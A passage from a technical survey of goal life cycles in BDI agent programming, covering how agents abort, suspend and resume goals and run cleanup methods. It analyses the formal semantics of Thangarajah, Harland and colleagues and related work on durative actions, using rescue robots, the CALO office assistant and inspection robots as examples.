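Here C is the condition to maintain, and π is a method for predicting whether C is about to become false. The agent adopts the recovery goal R if C is false, and the preventive goal P if π predicts that C will become false. The maintain goal ends when its success condition S or its failure condition F becomes true. For Alpha, C is that the remaining charge exceeds the time needed to return to the base. R and P are both the achieve goal of recharging, and S and F are never true, so the maintain goal can go on indefinitely.

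### Aborting and suspending in each state

The life cycle has four main states. A pending goal is one that the agent has noted but not begun. Only a maintain goal can be waiting, which means that the agent is monitoring its condition and has no need to act. An active goal is one that the agent is working on, and a suspended goal is on hold. What an abort or a suspension involves depends on the state and on the type of goal:

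| State and type | To abort the goal | To suspend the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Pending, any type | drop it | put it on hold |
| Waiting, maintain | drop it | stop monitoring the condition |
| Active, perform or achieve | run the abort methods, then drop it | run the suspend methods and keep the plan |
| Active, maintain | abort the recovery goal, then drop the maintain goal | abort the recovery goal, then put the maintain goal on hold |
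| Suspended, perform or achieve, with a plan | run the abort methods, then drop it | already on hold |
| Suspended, maintain | drop it | already on hold |

A pending or waiting goal needs no cleanup because it has no plan. A suspended goal may need as much cleanup as an active one, but the 2008 semantics had no rule for aborting it.

The 2011 paper includes the cleanup in its prose and diagrams, but not in its formal rules. Under those rules, aborting a goal has exactly the same effect as dropping it. The goal is deleted, and no abort method runs.

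### Suspending a maintain goal

If Alpha suspends the goal of staying charged while on its way to recharge, it aborts the recharging goal instead of suspending it too. Thangarajah and colleagues state this rule without arguing for it, but one possible reason is that a recovery goal responds to one particular violation of the condition. When the agent resumes the maintain goal, the condition may hold again, or the agent may need to prevent a violation instead of repairing one. The agent does not need the old recovery goal because it can put the maintain goal back in the waiting state, check the condition and adopt a new recovery goal if necessary.

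This is dangerous for a battery. Suppose Alpha is 20 minutes from the base when its charge falls to 20 minutes, and it sets off to recharge. Five minutes later, an operator suspends the maintain goal so that Alpha can help Charlie. Alpha abandons the journey and drives in the opposite direction for five minutes. It is now 20 minutes from the base with 10 minutes of charge. Alpha doesn't monitor the condition while the goal is suspended, so nothing in the life cycle makes it turn back. When it resumes the goal, it detects the violation and tries to recharge, but runs out of power on the way.

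A reconsideration condition based on the charge would not have helped here, because the charge was already too low when the operator suspended the goal. Suspending the goal would have been safe only if Alpha had charge to spare at that point and the condition resumed the goal before the spare charge ran out.

The agent can also suspend the recovery goal without suspending the maintain goal. The maintain goal then remains active because the recovery has not finished. Since an agent responds to a violation only when the maintain goal is in the waiting state, Alpha would not start another attempt to recharge.

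### Five choices when the agent reconsiders a goal

When an agent reconsiders a suspended perform or achieve goal, it has five choices. Suppose Alpha put its search on hold in column 8 of its area to help Charlie, and the survivor has now reached the base:

1. **Abort.** Alpha runs the abort method and gives up the search, perhaps because the rescue coordinator has called it off.
2. **Suspend again.** Alpha leaves the search on hold, for example until it has recharged.
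3. **Reactivate.** Alpha runs any resume methods and continues the old plan from column 8.
4. **Restart.** Alpha ends the old plan and makes the goal pending again. If it later activates the goal, it can choose a different plan.
5. **Drop.** Alpha discards the goal, for instance because Bravo has searched the remaining columns.

Before a restart, the agent terminates the old plan and runs cleanup methods, a step called unwinding. Thangarajah and colleagues have the agent take a similar step when it drops a goal, although elsewhere in the paper they define dropping as discarding a goal with no further action.

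The state a goal was in before its suspension limits which states it can enter next. If Alpha suspended the search goal while it was pending, the goal has to become pending again before it can become active.

### A condition and a decision

In the formal version, each goal has a set of rules of the form ⟨condition, operation⟩. When the agent believes the condition, it applies the operation to the goal. If Alpha suspends an active search, it adds two rules to the goal:

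```
⟨ RC ∧ reconsider(search),  reconsider ⟩
⟨ RC ∧ reactivate(search),  reactivate ⟩
```

RC is the reconsideration condition, for example that the survivor is at the base. Each condition also includes a belief that Alpha adds when it has decided what to do with the goal. `reconsider` makes the goal pending, and `reactivate` makes it active. A goal that was pending when Alpha suspended it gets only the first rule. After applying either operation, Alpha removes both rules, so it can attach a different condition the next time.

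The condition alone is not enough. After Alpha helps Charlie, the survivor is at the base, so RC is true, but Alpha has only 30 minutes of charge left and needs at least 15 to reach the place where it stopped searching. It would have to turn back as soon as it arrived. The decision alone is not enough either, because Alpha could then go back to searching while still carrying the survivor.

The rule is stricter than the paper's description of it, in which the reconsideration condition (RC) is a note from the agent to itself and the agent may resume a goal before RC holds. But suppose Charlie takes Alpha's place halfway to the base, leaving Alpha free to search. Alpha adds `reactivate(search)`, but nothing happens until the survivor reaches the base, because RC is still false. To avoid the delay, the programmer would have to include "or Alpha is no longer needed" in RC.

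A programmer also has to delete old decisions, because the rules for changing a goal's state don't change the agent's beliefs. If Alpha still believes `reactivate(search)` when the search is next suspended, the search will resume as soon as the new condition holds, without Alpha deliberating again.

### One suspension and one aborted request

Alpha's search plan has eleven steps, one for each of the ten columns in its area and one for returning to the base. Thangarajah and colleagues trace the plan through the whole rescue. The part below includes a successful rescue and a call for help that Alpha answers too late:

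| Stage | What happens | Search goal | Rescue or help goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Alpha finds a survivor in column 2 | active | none |
| 4 | Alpha puts the search on hold | suspended | pending |
| 5 | Alpha calls Bravo, and they carry the survivor to the base | suspended | active |
| 6 | the survivor is at the base | suspended | succeeded and dropped |
| 7–8 | Alpha returns to column 2 and continues | pending, then active | none |
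| 9 | Bravo calls for help while Alpha is in column 5 | active | pending |
| 10 | Alpha puts the search on hold and sets off | suspended | active |
| 11 | Bravo reports that its survivor is already at the base | suspended | aborted |
| 12 | Alpha returns to column 5 and continues | active | none |

The goal of staying charged is in the waiting state throughout. Each time Alpha resumes the search, it first drives back to the column where it left off.

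The aborted help goal needs no other cleanup, since Alpha has done nothing for Bravo except travel. If Alpha had asked Charlie to come too, it would have needed an abort method to tell Charlie to turn back. One could also count this goal as a success, because its success condition is that Bravo is satisfied, and Alpha learns this from a message like the one Bravo sent.

Both suspensions in the trace have the same reconsideration condition, that the survivor is at the base. Unless the condition identifies a particular survivor, it is already true when Bravo calls, because the person Alpha found in column 2 is at the base. In that case, only the need for an explicit decision prevents Alpha from immediately resuming its search and leaving Bravo without help.

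### What changed in 2014

*An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2014) is the journal version, and about half of its material is new or heavily revised. A Mars rover replaces the rescue robots as the example, and the waiting state becomes the monitoring state. Perform goals are no longer a separate type, because a programmer can write one as an achieve goal whose success condition is that a plan has succeeded.

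The main addition for cleanup is an aborting state. When the agent aborts an active or suspended goal, it replaces the goal's plan with a request for an abort method, runs the method it finds, and then drops the goal. The agent may take the abort method from a library or construct one when it aborts the goal. Either way, it has already discarded the old plan, so it can use only its beliefs to tell how far the work had got.

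The rover also has to abort a suspended goal. It has a four-step plan for its experiments, which it suspends during the third step to recharge and again during the fourth to examine an interesting rock. Before it can resume the experiments, it has to leave for its base to arrive by dusk, so it aborts them, and the abort method saves the results so far.

The new rules also lose some of the earlier protection. Aborting a goal also aborts its subgoal, but no rule makes the goal's abort method wait for the subgoal's, so cleanup may not run from the bottom up. A goal that succeeds through an outside event gets no cleanup, whereas in the 2011 prose its abort methods run.

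Harland and colleagues also changed how agents handle maintain goals. When the rover suspends a maintain goal, it now suspends the recovery goal too, and a new operation, *re-respond*, resumes both. The rover can therefore continue an interrupted recovery, although the formal rule makes it choose a plan again. If the rover instead returns the maintain goal to monitoring, it aborts the recovery goal according to the prose description, but reactivates it under the formal rules. Under the formal rules, the rover could therefore be recharging and monitoring at the same time, and a new violation would make it adopt a second recharging goal.

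Keeping the recovery goal doesn't remove the danger that Alpha faced, because the agent still doesn't monitor a maintain goal's condition while the goal is suspended. In a longer version of the rover example, the rover suspends its scientific work at dusk and resumes it at dawn, but leaves the battery goal running all night as "a critical health goal". The agent drops a maintain goal if its recovery goal fails, which can also leave its condition unmonitored. The rover then depends on emergency programming outside the agent.

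The 2014 rules no longer contain a reconsideration condition for suspended goals in general. The agent only needs to believe that it has decided to reactivate a goal, which fits the idea of the condition as a note. Some other part of the agent now has to watch for the condition and make the decision. *A Computationally Grounded Model for Goal Processing in BDI Agents* identifies this as a gap in the research, which has dealt more with goal states than with the deliberation that should move a goal between them.

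The formal rules also omit suspend and resume methods, and they clear a goal's stored plan when the agent reactivates the goal. In the rover's trace, the agent then selects a plan consisting of the remaining experiments. This works only if plan selection accounts for which experiments the rover has finished. Otherwise, the rover might start again from the first one.

Some later work omits the suspended state. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, in *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems*, count a goal as suspended whenever the agent chooses no rule for it, and as reactivated when the agent next chooses one. Their longer treatment, *Maintenance commitments* (2023), also combines dropping and aborting into a single operation. This simplification suits their subject, which is how agents' goals fit with their promises to one another. They do not model plans, so their agents have no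 half-finished plans to clean up.

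## One semantics for aborting, suspending and resuming

Suppose Alice puts her paper on hold, and two weeks later her travel money goes to a colleague, so she cancels the submission. CALO then has to abort a suspended goal. Neither earlier translation covers this case, because the 2007 translation has no suspended goals and the 2008 translation has no aborts. Harland and colleagues replaced both with a single translation into CAN, in an article published online in December 2015 and in print in 2017.

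### Why the two translations don't add up

If a programmer applies both translations to a plan library, adding the abort methods first and then the guards for suspension, no abort can start during a suspension. The guards keep every goal construct's failure condition false during that time, and an abort starts only when one of those conditions becomes true. Alice's cancellation would therefore have no effect until she resumed the paper. CALO would then send the manager a new clearance request and withdraw it a moment later.

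Merging the two sets of beliefs causes a different error, because `a(v)` has a different meaning in each translation. The abort procedure uses this predicate to check whether the plans below have finished their cleanup. In the 2008 translation, `a(v)` means that v can take a step now. Nothing in a suspended tree is active in this sense, so the top plan seems to have no children left, and the agent immediately deletes everything below it. Suppose Alice's conference trip is aborted while on hold, and the plan for collecting quotes has an abort method that asks the travel office to close its file. CALO would delete that method before running it, and the file would stay open.

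The combined translation has a separate predicate for each meaning. `active(v)` means the agent has started v and not finished with it, and stays true during a suspension. `ready(v)` means v may take a step. Ordinary steps require `ready`, while aborts depend on `active`.

### A plan and its monitor

A library entry `e : c ← P` becomes `e : c ←` followed by the code below. PF, PA, PS and PR are the plan's failure, abort, suspend and resume methods, and `FC(v)`, `AC(v)`, `SC(v)` and `RC(v)` are the conditions for running them. From the alternatives in braces, the agent runs one whose condition is true.

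```
+active(v);
( ( Goal( ¬active(v),
          AC(v) ∨ FC(v),
          (trans(v, P); −active(v)) ▷ +failed(v) )
    ▷ ( {AC(v) : PA,  FC(v) : PF}; −active(v); ?false ) )
  ‖
  Goal( ¬active(v),
        false,
        (SC(v) ∨ RC(v)) ::
          {SC(v) : +suspended(v); PS,
           RC(v) : −suspended(v); PR};
        ?false ) )
```

The first goal construct and the alternatives after it handle success, failure and aborts much as in the 2007 code. The second construct is the monitor, which here handles one suspension or resumption at a time, restarting after each one until the plan ends.

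As in 2008, every step of the plan gets a guard, which `trans(v, P)` adds. For example, OCPLAN1 becomes

```
ready(v) :: scr;  (ready(v) ∧ responded) :: nil;
ready(v) :: ?positive;  ready(v) :: +clear
```

If the plan contains a subgoal with success condition φs and failure condition φf, these become

`ready(v) ∧ φs` and `(ready(v) ∧ φf) ∨ AC(v)`

The abort condition doesn't require `ready(v)`, so an abort can end the subgoal even while the plan is on hold.

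Goals and plans have separate contexts in this translation. In the manuscript example, Obtain Clearance has the context [4, 3, 2, 1] and OCPLAN1 has [5, 4, 3, 2, 1], so CALO can abort the plan without aborting the goal.

### From a signal to the right cleanup

A decision to stop or continue something arrives as one of three beliefs: `abort(v)`, `suspend(v)` or `resume(v)`. A single signal at the top of the tree has to start the right cleanup at every level, and in the right order. The definitions below do this filtering, with two helper predicates folded into the first two rows:

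| Predicate | Definition | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| `to_abort(v)` | abort(v) ∨ ¬in_condition(v) ∨ to_abort(parent(v)) | a subgoal continuing after an abort of its parent |
| `to_suspend(v)` | (suspend(v) ∧ ¬resume(v)) ∨ to_suspend(parent(v)) | a subgoal continuing after its parent's suspension |
| `pause(v)` | to_abort(v) ∨ to_suspend(v) | further steps between the decision and the cleanup |
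| `ready(v)` | ¬pause(v) ∧ ¬suspended(v) | further steps during a suspension |
| `FC(v)` | failed(v) | a failure method running when the plan has not failed |
| `AC(v)` | to_abort(v), and no child of v is active | a parent's abort method running before its children's |
| `SC(v)` | (suspend(v) ∨ suspended(parent(v))) ∧ pause(v) | a child's suspend method running before its parent's |
| `RC(v)` | resume(v) ∨ (suspended(v) ∧ ¬suspend(v) ∧ ¬suspended(parent(v))) | a child resuming before its parent |

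When Alice cancels the paper while it is on hold, every goal and plan in progress is both active and suspended. The abort goes as follows:

| Step | What CALO does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | adds `abort` for Support Manuscript Submission | `to_abort` is true of the whole tree, but `AC` only of OCPLAN1 and TWPPLAN |
| 2 | runs `ccr` for OCPLAN1 and an empty method for TWPPLAN, then marks both as inactive | `AC` becomes true of the two goals above them |
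| 3 | drops Obtain Clearance and Track Writing Paper | `AC` becomes true of SMSPLAN |
| 4 | runs `cpn` and marks SMSPLAN as inactive | `AC` becomes true of Support Manuscript Submission |
| 5 | drops Support Manuscript Submission | the abort is complete |

`ready` is false throughout, so no ordinary step can run, and CALO can clean up without resuming anything. CALO already withdrew the request when Alice put the paper on hold, so step 2 withdraws it a second time unless the abort method checks for this.

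### Errors in the definitions

In several places, the formal definitions don't match the behaviour that Harland and colleagues describe in prose. The most serious mismatch is in how they treat in-conditions during a suspension. Suppose CALO is entering Alice's details on the conference website, under a plan whose in-condition is an active web session, and she puts the trip on hold for a week. According to the prose, a resume method can log in again if the session has lapsed. But `to_abort` becomes true whenever an in-condition is false, even if the plan is suspended. CALO therefore aborts the plan when the website logs it out on the first night, and there is nothing left to resume a week later. The definition could instead ignore in-conditions while a plan is suspended.

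That change would not be enough, because the monitor deletes `suspended(v)` before it runs the resume method. The plan becomes ready immediately, so CALO could return to the form while still logging in. The 2008 monitor ran the resume method first and then deleted `suspended(v)`. The new monitor also adds `suspended(v)` before running the suspend method, so a subgoal's suspend method can start while its parent's is still running. Swapping the two steps within each alternative would restore the earlier behaviour.

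The suspend method can also repeat. `SC(v)` stays true after CALO suspends a plan, because its definition doesn't exclude plans that are already suspended. The monitor then restarts and runs the method again, so the manager could get repeated cancellations until Alice resumed the paper. Adding `¬suspended(v)` to `SC(v)` would stop the repetition. Deleting the original `suspend` signal instead would make `RC` true at the top of the tree, and CALO would resume the paper.

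The combined translation also has a gap when an agent starts one plan from another by posting an event, as BDI agents usually do. Unlike both earlier translations, it doesn't pass the context along with the event. If the agent then aborts the first plan, it finds no active child and deletes the second plan without running that plan's abort method. The manuscript example avoids this problem because each subgoal is a goal construct inside its parent's plan. Omitting the context does have the advantage of preventing the agent from mistakenly aborting or pausing a cleanup plan that an abort method starts by posting an event, which could happen under the earlier translations.

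The worked translation of the manuscript example contains a slip. CALO adds the belief `active(1)`, where 1 is the outermost context, and then starts a goal whose success condition is `¬active(2.1)`. Nothing has added `active(2.1)`, so the goal would succeed before CALO had allocated a paper number. The general definition uses the same context in both places, so it doesn't have this error.

### The cost of the translation

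A translated goal with one plan typically needs three extra goals, each with its own plan. One monitors the original goal for suspension and resumption, another monitors the plan, and the third runs the plan's body and watches for an abort. At that rate, the three main goals of the manuscript example need nine extra goals and nine extra plans.

If nobody suspends or resumes anything, the monitors never get past their first guard. But the guards on ordinary steps add work. Before each step, CALO has to check every level above OCPLAN1 for signals and false in-conditions to find out whether OCPLAN1 is ready. Harland and colleagues don't report running times, so the overhead in a large agent program is unclear from their article.

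In return, the waiting guard is the only special machinery the translated program needs. Like the original program, it consists of rules that pair an event and a condition with a plan. Harland and colleagues therefore present the translation as a specification for any agent language with rules of this kind, whether a compiler expands the program in advance or an interpreter expands it as it runs.

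### Orpheus and its traces

To test the translation, Harland and colleagues wrote a prototype called Orpheus in about 1,100 lines of Prolog. They don't intend it as another agent programming language. Orpheus contains an interpreter for CAN, the translation, and some code for the manuscript example. In each cycle it processes events, determines whether to abort, suspend or resume any goals, and then performs one step in each parallel branch.

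They ran it on an uninterrupted submission and on five situations: Alice cancels, puts the paper on hold, resumes it, cancels while it is on hold, or gets a promotion. The article summarises the traces and also lists the cleanup methods of each plan, so a reader can check one against the other:

| Situation | Cleanup according to the plans' methods | Cleanup in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cancels | withdraw the request, cancel the number | the same |
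| Alice puts the paper on hold | withdraw the request | withdraw the request, cancel the number |
| Alice resumes the paper | send the request again | none |
| Alice cancels while the paper is on hold | withdraw the request, cancel the number | the same, although both had already happened during the suspension |
| Alice gets a promotion | withdraw the request | the same |

The two traces without a suspension agree with the specification, but the other two do not, including the one that covers both putting the paper on hold and resuming it. SMSPLAN has an empty suspend method because Alice still expects to use her paper number, but CALO cancels the number at step 9. OCPLAN1 has a resume method that sends the clearance request again, but when Alice resumes the paper at step 12, CALO goes straight back to waiting for a response.

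The order is also wrong, because CALO is supposed to work from the top down and suspend the submission before Obtain Clearance. In the trace, it finishes with Obtain Clearance at step 9 and with the submission at step 11. Apart from the names of the signals, this part of the trace matches the trace of an abort.

Even so, the run succeeds. At step 14 CALO receives a message that the manager has approved the paper, and it submits the paper at step 16. A real manager would have had no request to approve, because CALO had withdrawn its request and never sent another. The researchers supplied the approval, like the other outside events, as input to the run. If a simulated manager had answered only open requests, CALO would have kept waiting, and the missing resume method would have been obvious. The paper submitted at step 16 would also have had an obsolete number. This isn't visible in CALO's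 beliefs, which still include `allocated` and `requested` at the end.

The article's prose is inconsistent on the same points. In the walkthrough of the translation, CALO resends the request when Alice resumes the paper, but in the commentary on the trace, the suspended plans have no resume methods and CALO suspends them by running abort methods. The prototype may have reused its abort code for suspensions, or the published summary may contain copying errors. Either way, the trace shows each cleanup running once per suspension, while the formal definitions would repeat it, so Orpheus probably wasn't running exactly those definitions.

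Harland and colleagues conclude that the prototype "shows the operational correctness of our mechanisms" on their case study. The traces support this conclusion for aborting a goal or plan that is not suspended, though only for one small tree. The published trace of suspending and resuming is evidence against it. The trace of aborting a suspended goal, the case that most needed a combined semantics, starts from the same faulty suspension, but it does show the abort going ahead without the goal being resumed.

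The article does not prove any properties of the translation. Harland and colleagues say that proofs would have made the article much longer and leave them to future work. A proof could cover cases that no single run can, such as an abort that arrives while a suspend method is still running. One useful property would be that each suspension runs a plan's suspend method exactly once, and trying to prove it would have exposed the error in `SC(v)`. Another would be that a plan takes no further step until its resume method has finished, but this property also fails because of the order of steps in the monitor.

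### The four versions compared

The table below compares the formal rules of the abort translation, the suspension translation, the goal life cycle and the combined translation. Anything a paper describes only in prose counts as missing.

| Feature | Abort (2007) | Suspension (2008) | Life cycle (2010–11) | Combined (2015, in print 2017) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abort methods | yes, bottom up | no aborts | no; an abort deletes the goal | yes, bottom up |
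| Suspend and resume methods | no suspension | yes, top down | no | yes, but the order is not secure |
| Abort of a suspended goal | no | no | yes, without cleanup | yes, with cleanup |
| One parallel branch fails | the agent aborts the other | the agent drops the other | the agent drops the other | the agent drops the other |
| An outside event settles the goal | the agent aborts the plan | the agent drops the plan | the agent drops the goal and plan | the agent drops the plan |
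| False in-condition | not covered | not covered | not covered | the agent aborts the plan |
| One subgoal may continue during a suspension | no | yes | no | no |
| Reconsideration conditions | no | no | yes | no |
| Maintain goals | no | no | yes | no |
| Prototype | planned | planned | about 700 lines of Prolog | about 1,100 lines of Prolog |

The combined translation therefore adds the abort of a suspended goal with cleanup, but it lacks something from each of the earlier versions. In 2008, Thangarajah and colleagues let a programmer exempt a subgoal from a suspension, so that CALO could fill in the last few fields of a form. The combined definitions have no such exemption, because a `resume` signal for a subgoal cancels only that subgoal's own `suspend` signal, and pausing the plan above still pauses the subgoal. In the prose, however, a suspend method may still let work continue.

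In the life cycle of Thangarajah and colleagues, each suspended goal had a reconsideration condition. In the combined version, a suspended goal waits for a `resume` signal, and some other part of the agent must decide when to send it. Harland and colleagues list reconsideration conditions as future work.

Cleanup has also become less reliable when an outside event settles the goal, because the rules then make the agent drop its current plan, although the prose specifies an abort. The promotion trace includes cleanup only because Alice's new rank makes the in-condition of OCPLAN1 false.

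The biggest loss is Thangarajah and colleagues' 2007 rule that the agent aborts one parallel branch when the other fails. If Alice finds a fatal flaw in her results, the agent now drops the clearance branch without running its abort method. SMSPLAN's failure method is empty, so the manager still has a request for a paper that Alice won't finish. Harland and colleagues leave this case to future work, but expect the implementation to be straightforward once the agent can tell which goals a failure has made pointless. Until then, a programmer can make SMSPLAN's failure method withdraw the request, but this ties the submission plan to one way of obtaining clearance.

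## Actions in progress and cleanup that fails

Harland and colleagues simplify their semantics with two assumptions. They treat each action as a single step, so an agent aborting a plan lets the current action finish. They also assume that cleanup methods always end, never fail, and are never aborted or suspended. Letting an action finish is fine for CALO, which mostly sends short messages, but a robot's action can last for minutes and do damage if the agent can't stop it. Cleanup can fail even in an office, for example if the mail server is down when CALO has to withdraw a clearance request.

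### Actions that take time

Agent programmers have often worked around long actions. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso et al., 2020) describes the workaround in Gwendolen, a BDI language whose programs a model checker can verify. The action only starts a process, and a "wait for" construct then suspends the intention until the agent believes a given condition holds.

Dennis and Fisher (2014), in *Actions with Durations and Failures in BDI Languages*, report using this construct for a simulated spacecraft flying to an asteroid. While the intention waited, the agent could still deal with a faulty thruster. But if the damage put the asteroid out of reach, the agent needed separate plans to recognise this, drop the goal and tell the control systems to stop. Nothing in the program linked those plans to the action they were meant to stop, so a programmer could easily forget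 to write them.

Dennis and Fisher point out that an action with a duration can fail in two ways. It can end without the intended result, as when a robot stops in the wrong place, and then the agent only needs a new plan. It can also go wrong while it is still running, as when the robot is driving away from its target. Deleting the goal won't turn the motors off, so the agent has to abort the action by sending a stop command.

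They therefore give each action C a precondition, a postcondition and three further conditions: φs for success, φf for failure, and φa for an action that is still running but needs an abort. An action with an abort condition also has a partner, `abort(C)`, which stops it. If the agent's plan is `C; P`, meaning C followed by the rest of the plan, four rules apply:

| What happens | State of the goal | Plan |
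|---|---|---|
| the precondition holds, and the agent starts C | suspended | `C; P` |
| φs becomes true | active | `P` |
| φf becomes true | pending | none |
| φa becomes true | active | `abort(C); fail` |

The agent suspends the goal so that it can do other work and keep monitoring the action. If the action succeeds, the agent adds the postcondition to its beliefs and continues the plan. If the action fails, the agent reconsiders the goal. If the action is aborted, the agent waits for the stop command to take effect, and then `fail` makes it look for another plan.

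These rules replace the whole plan when an action fails or must be aborted, so they run no cleanup for the plan's earlier steps. They also send the stop command only when φa is true. To stop the robot when an operator cancels the goal during normal driving, the programmer has to include the cancellation in φa or put a stop command in the goal's abort method. *Implementing BDI Continual Temporal Planning for Robotic Agents* (2023) lets the agent's scheduler interrupt a plan by sending a request to the separate executor that runs it.

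### A robot that drives off course

Dennis and Fisher's example is a wheeled robot at position (0, 1) that has to reach (0, 2). Its plan is a single action, `move(1)`, with these conditions:

- **Success:** the motors are off and the robot is at (0, 2).
- **Failure:** the motors are off and the robot is somewhere else.
- **Abort:** the motors are on and the robot is farther from (0, 2) than at the previous reading.

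Suppose a damaged motor makes the robot drive in a curve. One reading puts it at (0.5, 1.5) and the next at (0.6, 1.6), so its distance from the target has grown from about 0.707 to about 0.721. The agent sends the stop command, waits until the motors are off, and then looks for a new plan.

The inequality in the published formula is reversed, so the formula would abort the move whenever the robot was getting closer. Even the intended condition may be too sensitive, because a small measurement error or a detour around an obstacle could trigger it.

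The stop command can fail too. Dennis and Fisher allow it half a second to take effect. In their example, the agent sends it at 5.6 seconds, and if the motors are still on after 6.1 seconds, the agent records that the abort has failed and reconsiders the goal. The robot is still driving, and the agent has no rule for trying to stop it again. The agent might choose another `move`, since the precondition of that action doesn't require the motors to be off.

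A time limit can cause the same problem. Dennis and Fisher suggest an optional default rule that treats any action that takes too long as failed. The agent then reconsiders the goal without sending a stop command. If the action can keep running, the programmer should put the time limit in the abort condition instead, which their framework allows.

### The Gwendolen implementation

Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Durative Actions with Failure Detection in Gwendolen*, added actions with durations to the language and demonstrated them in a simple case study. Stringer (2025), in *Adaptable Beliefs-Desires-Intentions Reasoning*, gives a fuller account, with the example of an inspection robot that drives along a hallway to photograph a fire exit. A person later checks the picture to see whether the exit is clear. The drive can end in three ways:

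- The robot reaches the exit, and the agent goes on to take the picture.
- The robot avoids obstacles and ends up at the entrance, at the opposite end of the hallway. The agent logs a failure and tries the same move again.
- After 300 seconds the robot is still driving. The agent sends a stop command and logs an abort.

The thesis is inconsistent about what follows an abort. Under the formal rule, the agent removes the move from its plan and continues with the next step, so it would photograph whatever was in front of the robot when it stopped. In the worked example, the move stays in the plan and the agent would repeat it, although Stringer says that abort conditions exist to prevent unsafe retries. Dennis and Fisher's version is safer because `fail` ends the plan before the agent reaches a step that relied on the move. Their agent also waits for evidence that the robot has stopped, whereas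 the Gwendolen rule lets the agent continue as soon as it sends the command.

Stringer tested the system on 1,950 simulated missions in three environments, making a growing share of the robot's moves take it to the wrong place or leave it where it was. The agent logged what each move did, learned new descriptions of the faulty ones and used a planner to repair its plans. When every move was faulty, it still completed 99% of its missions on a map with four locations and 58% on a map with nine. In the hallway environment, where only one move leads to the spot where the robot takes the picture, it completed 8%. The faulty moves ended by themselves, so the results measure how well the agent recovers from a failed action, not whether it can stop one that is still running.

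### The endless chain of cleanups

A cleanup method can be any program, so it can have cleanup methods of its own. Suppose CALO is withdrawing a clearance request and the mail server rejects the message. The plan for withdrawing requests might have a failure method that emails the manager's assistant, but that email would fail too. The plan for sending that email could have another failure method, and so on. To rule out such endless chains, Thangarajah and colleagues assume that abort methods never fail.

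They accept that cleanup methods will sometimes fail in practice. When one does, the agent stops running it and deliberates no further, so the manager still has the request and CALO has no goal that would lead it to try again.

If a resume method fails because it can't get back a resource that the plan needs, the default is instead to drop the goal, again without cleanup. Harland and colleagues suggest that the method could make the agent abort the goal rather than drop it.

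The combined translation doesn't implement the fallback for abort methods. It marks a plan as inactive only after the plan's abort method has succeeded. If CALO can't withdraw the request, OCPLAN1 still counts as active, so the abort method of SMSPLAN keeps waiting and the registry isn't notified that the paper number is obsolete. A failed message can therefore block an unrelated one. The programmer can prevent this by replacing each abort method PA with `PA ▷ nil`, which tries PA and does nothing if it fails.

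A method that never ends blocks the cleanup above it in the same way. For example, CALO might wait for the manager to acknowledge a withdrawal while the manager is on leave for a month.

### Retrying, switching methods and asking a person

If a cleanup method fails, the agent could retry it, switch to another or hand the problem to a person. Retrying suits a temporary fault, such as a mail server that is down for ten minutes. If the fault is likely to last, a method that doesn't depend on the same equipment is better. For instance, CALO could withdraw the request through the company's website. A person should take over when the agent has run out of methods or when a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

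CAN's existing constructs can combine these responses:

`Goal(withdrawn, late, !ccr) ▷ (!ccr_web ▷ +ask_alice)`

Here `!ccr` sends the withdrawal by email and waits for an acknowledgement, which makes `withdrawn` true. If sending fails, the goal construct starts `!ccr` again. When the time limit `late` passes, the construct fails and CALO tries the website. If that fails too, CALO adds the belief `ask_alice`, and another plan can respond by putting the task on Alice's list. The plan for `!ccr_web` needs its own time limit.

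The chain ends here because adding a belief always succeeds in CAN. Alice may not look at her list, so CALO should keep the belief until she confirms she has dealt with the request. Abandoning a failed method as a fallback would do less harm if the agent kept such a record.

### Finding out how far the plan got

Before cleaning up, an abort method has to determine what the plan has already done. The agent's beliefs may not be enough to tell, especially if an action was still running or the connection broke before a reply arrived. For example, CALO may not know whether the manager received a request.

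*ADF-EA* (2026), a system for agents that operate physical devices, treats an unresolved outcome differently from a failure. Suppose an agent has tried to open a cabinet and doesn't know whether it worked. If a reading shows that the door is still closed, the agent may be allowed to try again. If the door is open and the agent has no new reason to open it, the system rejects the repeat as redundant. If the door opened but later closed, opening it a second time counts as a repair, and the first attempt still counts as a success.

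An agent can also base the whole cleanup on the present state of the world. Has, Groza and Pomarlan (2024), in *Handling abort commands for household kitchen robots*, do this for a simulated robot that may receive an abort command while it is moving a bowl or cutting an onion. The program gives a planner the position and condition of every object in the kitchen. The planner then looks for a sequence of actions, such as closing a cupboard, moving an object or turning off a device, that will leave everything in a safe state, with perishable food in the fridge, for example. This goal is the same for every task. Nobody has to write an abort method for each task, and the robot doesn't need to know which step it had reached.

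This works well in a kitchen because the robot can see most of what it has to clean up. CALO can't see whether a manager is about to read an abstract, so it needs a record of its messages or a way to ask.

### Running the same cleanup twice

An agent may run a cleanup method again because it didn't get a reply the first time, or because one goal goes through two kinds of cleanup. For example, CALO might withdraw the same clearance request when a goal is suspended and again when it is aborted. The program above avoids this second kind of repetition because CALO already believes `withdrawn` after the suspension, so the goal construct succeeds without sending anything. However, the resume method has to delete that belief when it sends the request again. Otherwise, if Alice resumed the paper and later cancelled it, CALO would leave the new request with the manager.

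Checking beliefs can't prevent every repeat, because the manager's system may process a withdrawal whose acknowledgement never reaches CALO. The message should therefore be safe to send twice. CALO can safely repeat "Withdraw request 17" if the system ignores requests that are no longer open, but a second copy of "Withdraw Alice's latest request" might withdraw the request for another paper. Cancelling a paper number twice could also do harm if the registry had given the number to a colleague in the meantime.

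### When there is no time for cleanup

Harland and colleagues allow an agent to drop a goal in an emergency, but a robot that does this must still send the stop command. If a fire alarm sounds while the inspection robot is driving, the agent should first stop the drive and get the robot out of people's way. It can tell the inspector later that there will be no picture. An agent that drops a goal should therefore keep a list of the cleanup it still has to do. Unruh's group similarly separated immediate stabilization from later compensation.

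Aborting from the bottom up deals with running work at the bottom of the tree early, but an urgent step in a plan higher up has to wait for every method below it. The programmer may need a separate emergency routine that doesn't follow this order.

That routine should be simple and prepared in advance. Stringer gives the example of a drone whose faulty rotors make it lose an extra 10 metres of height each time it performs a navigation action. If the agent experimented to learn the action's new effects, it could crash the drone, so Stringer recommends a controlled stop rather than trying to recover.

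### Cleanup that interferes with other goals

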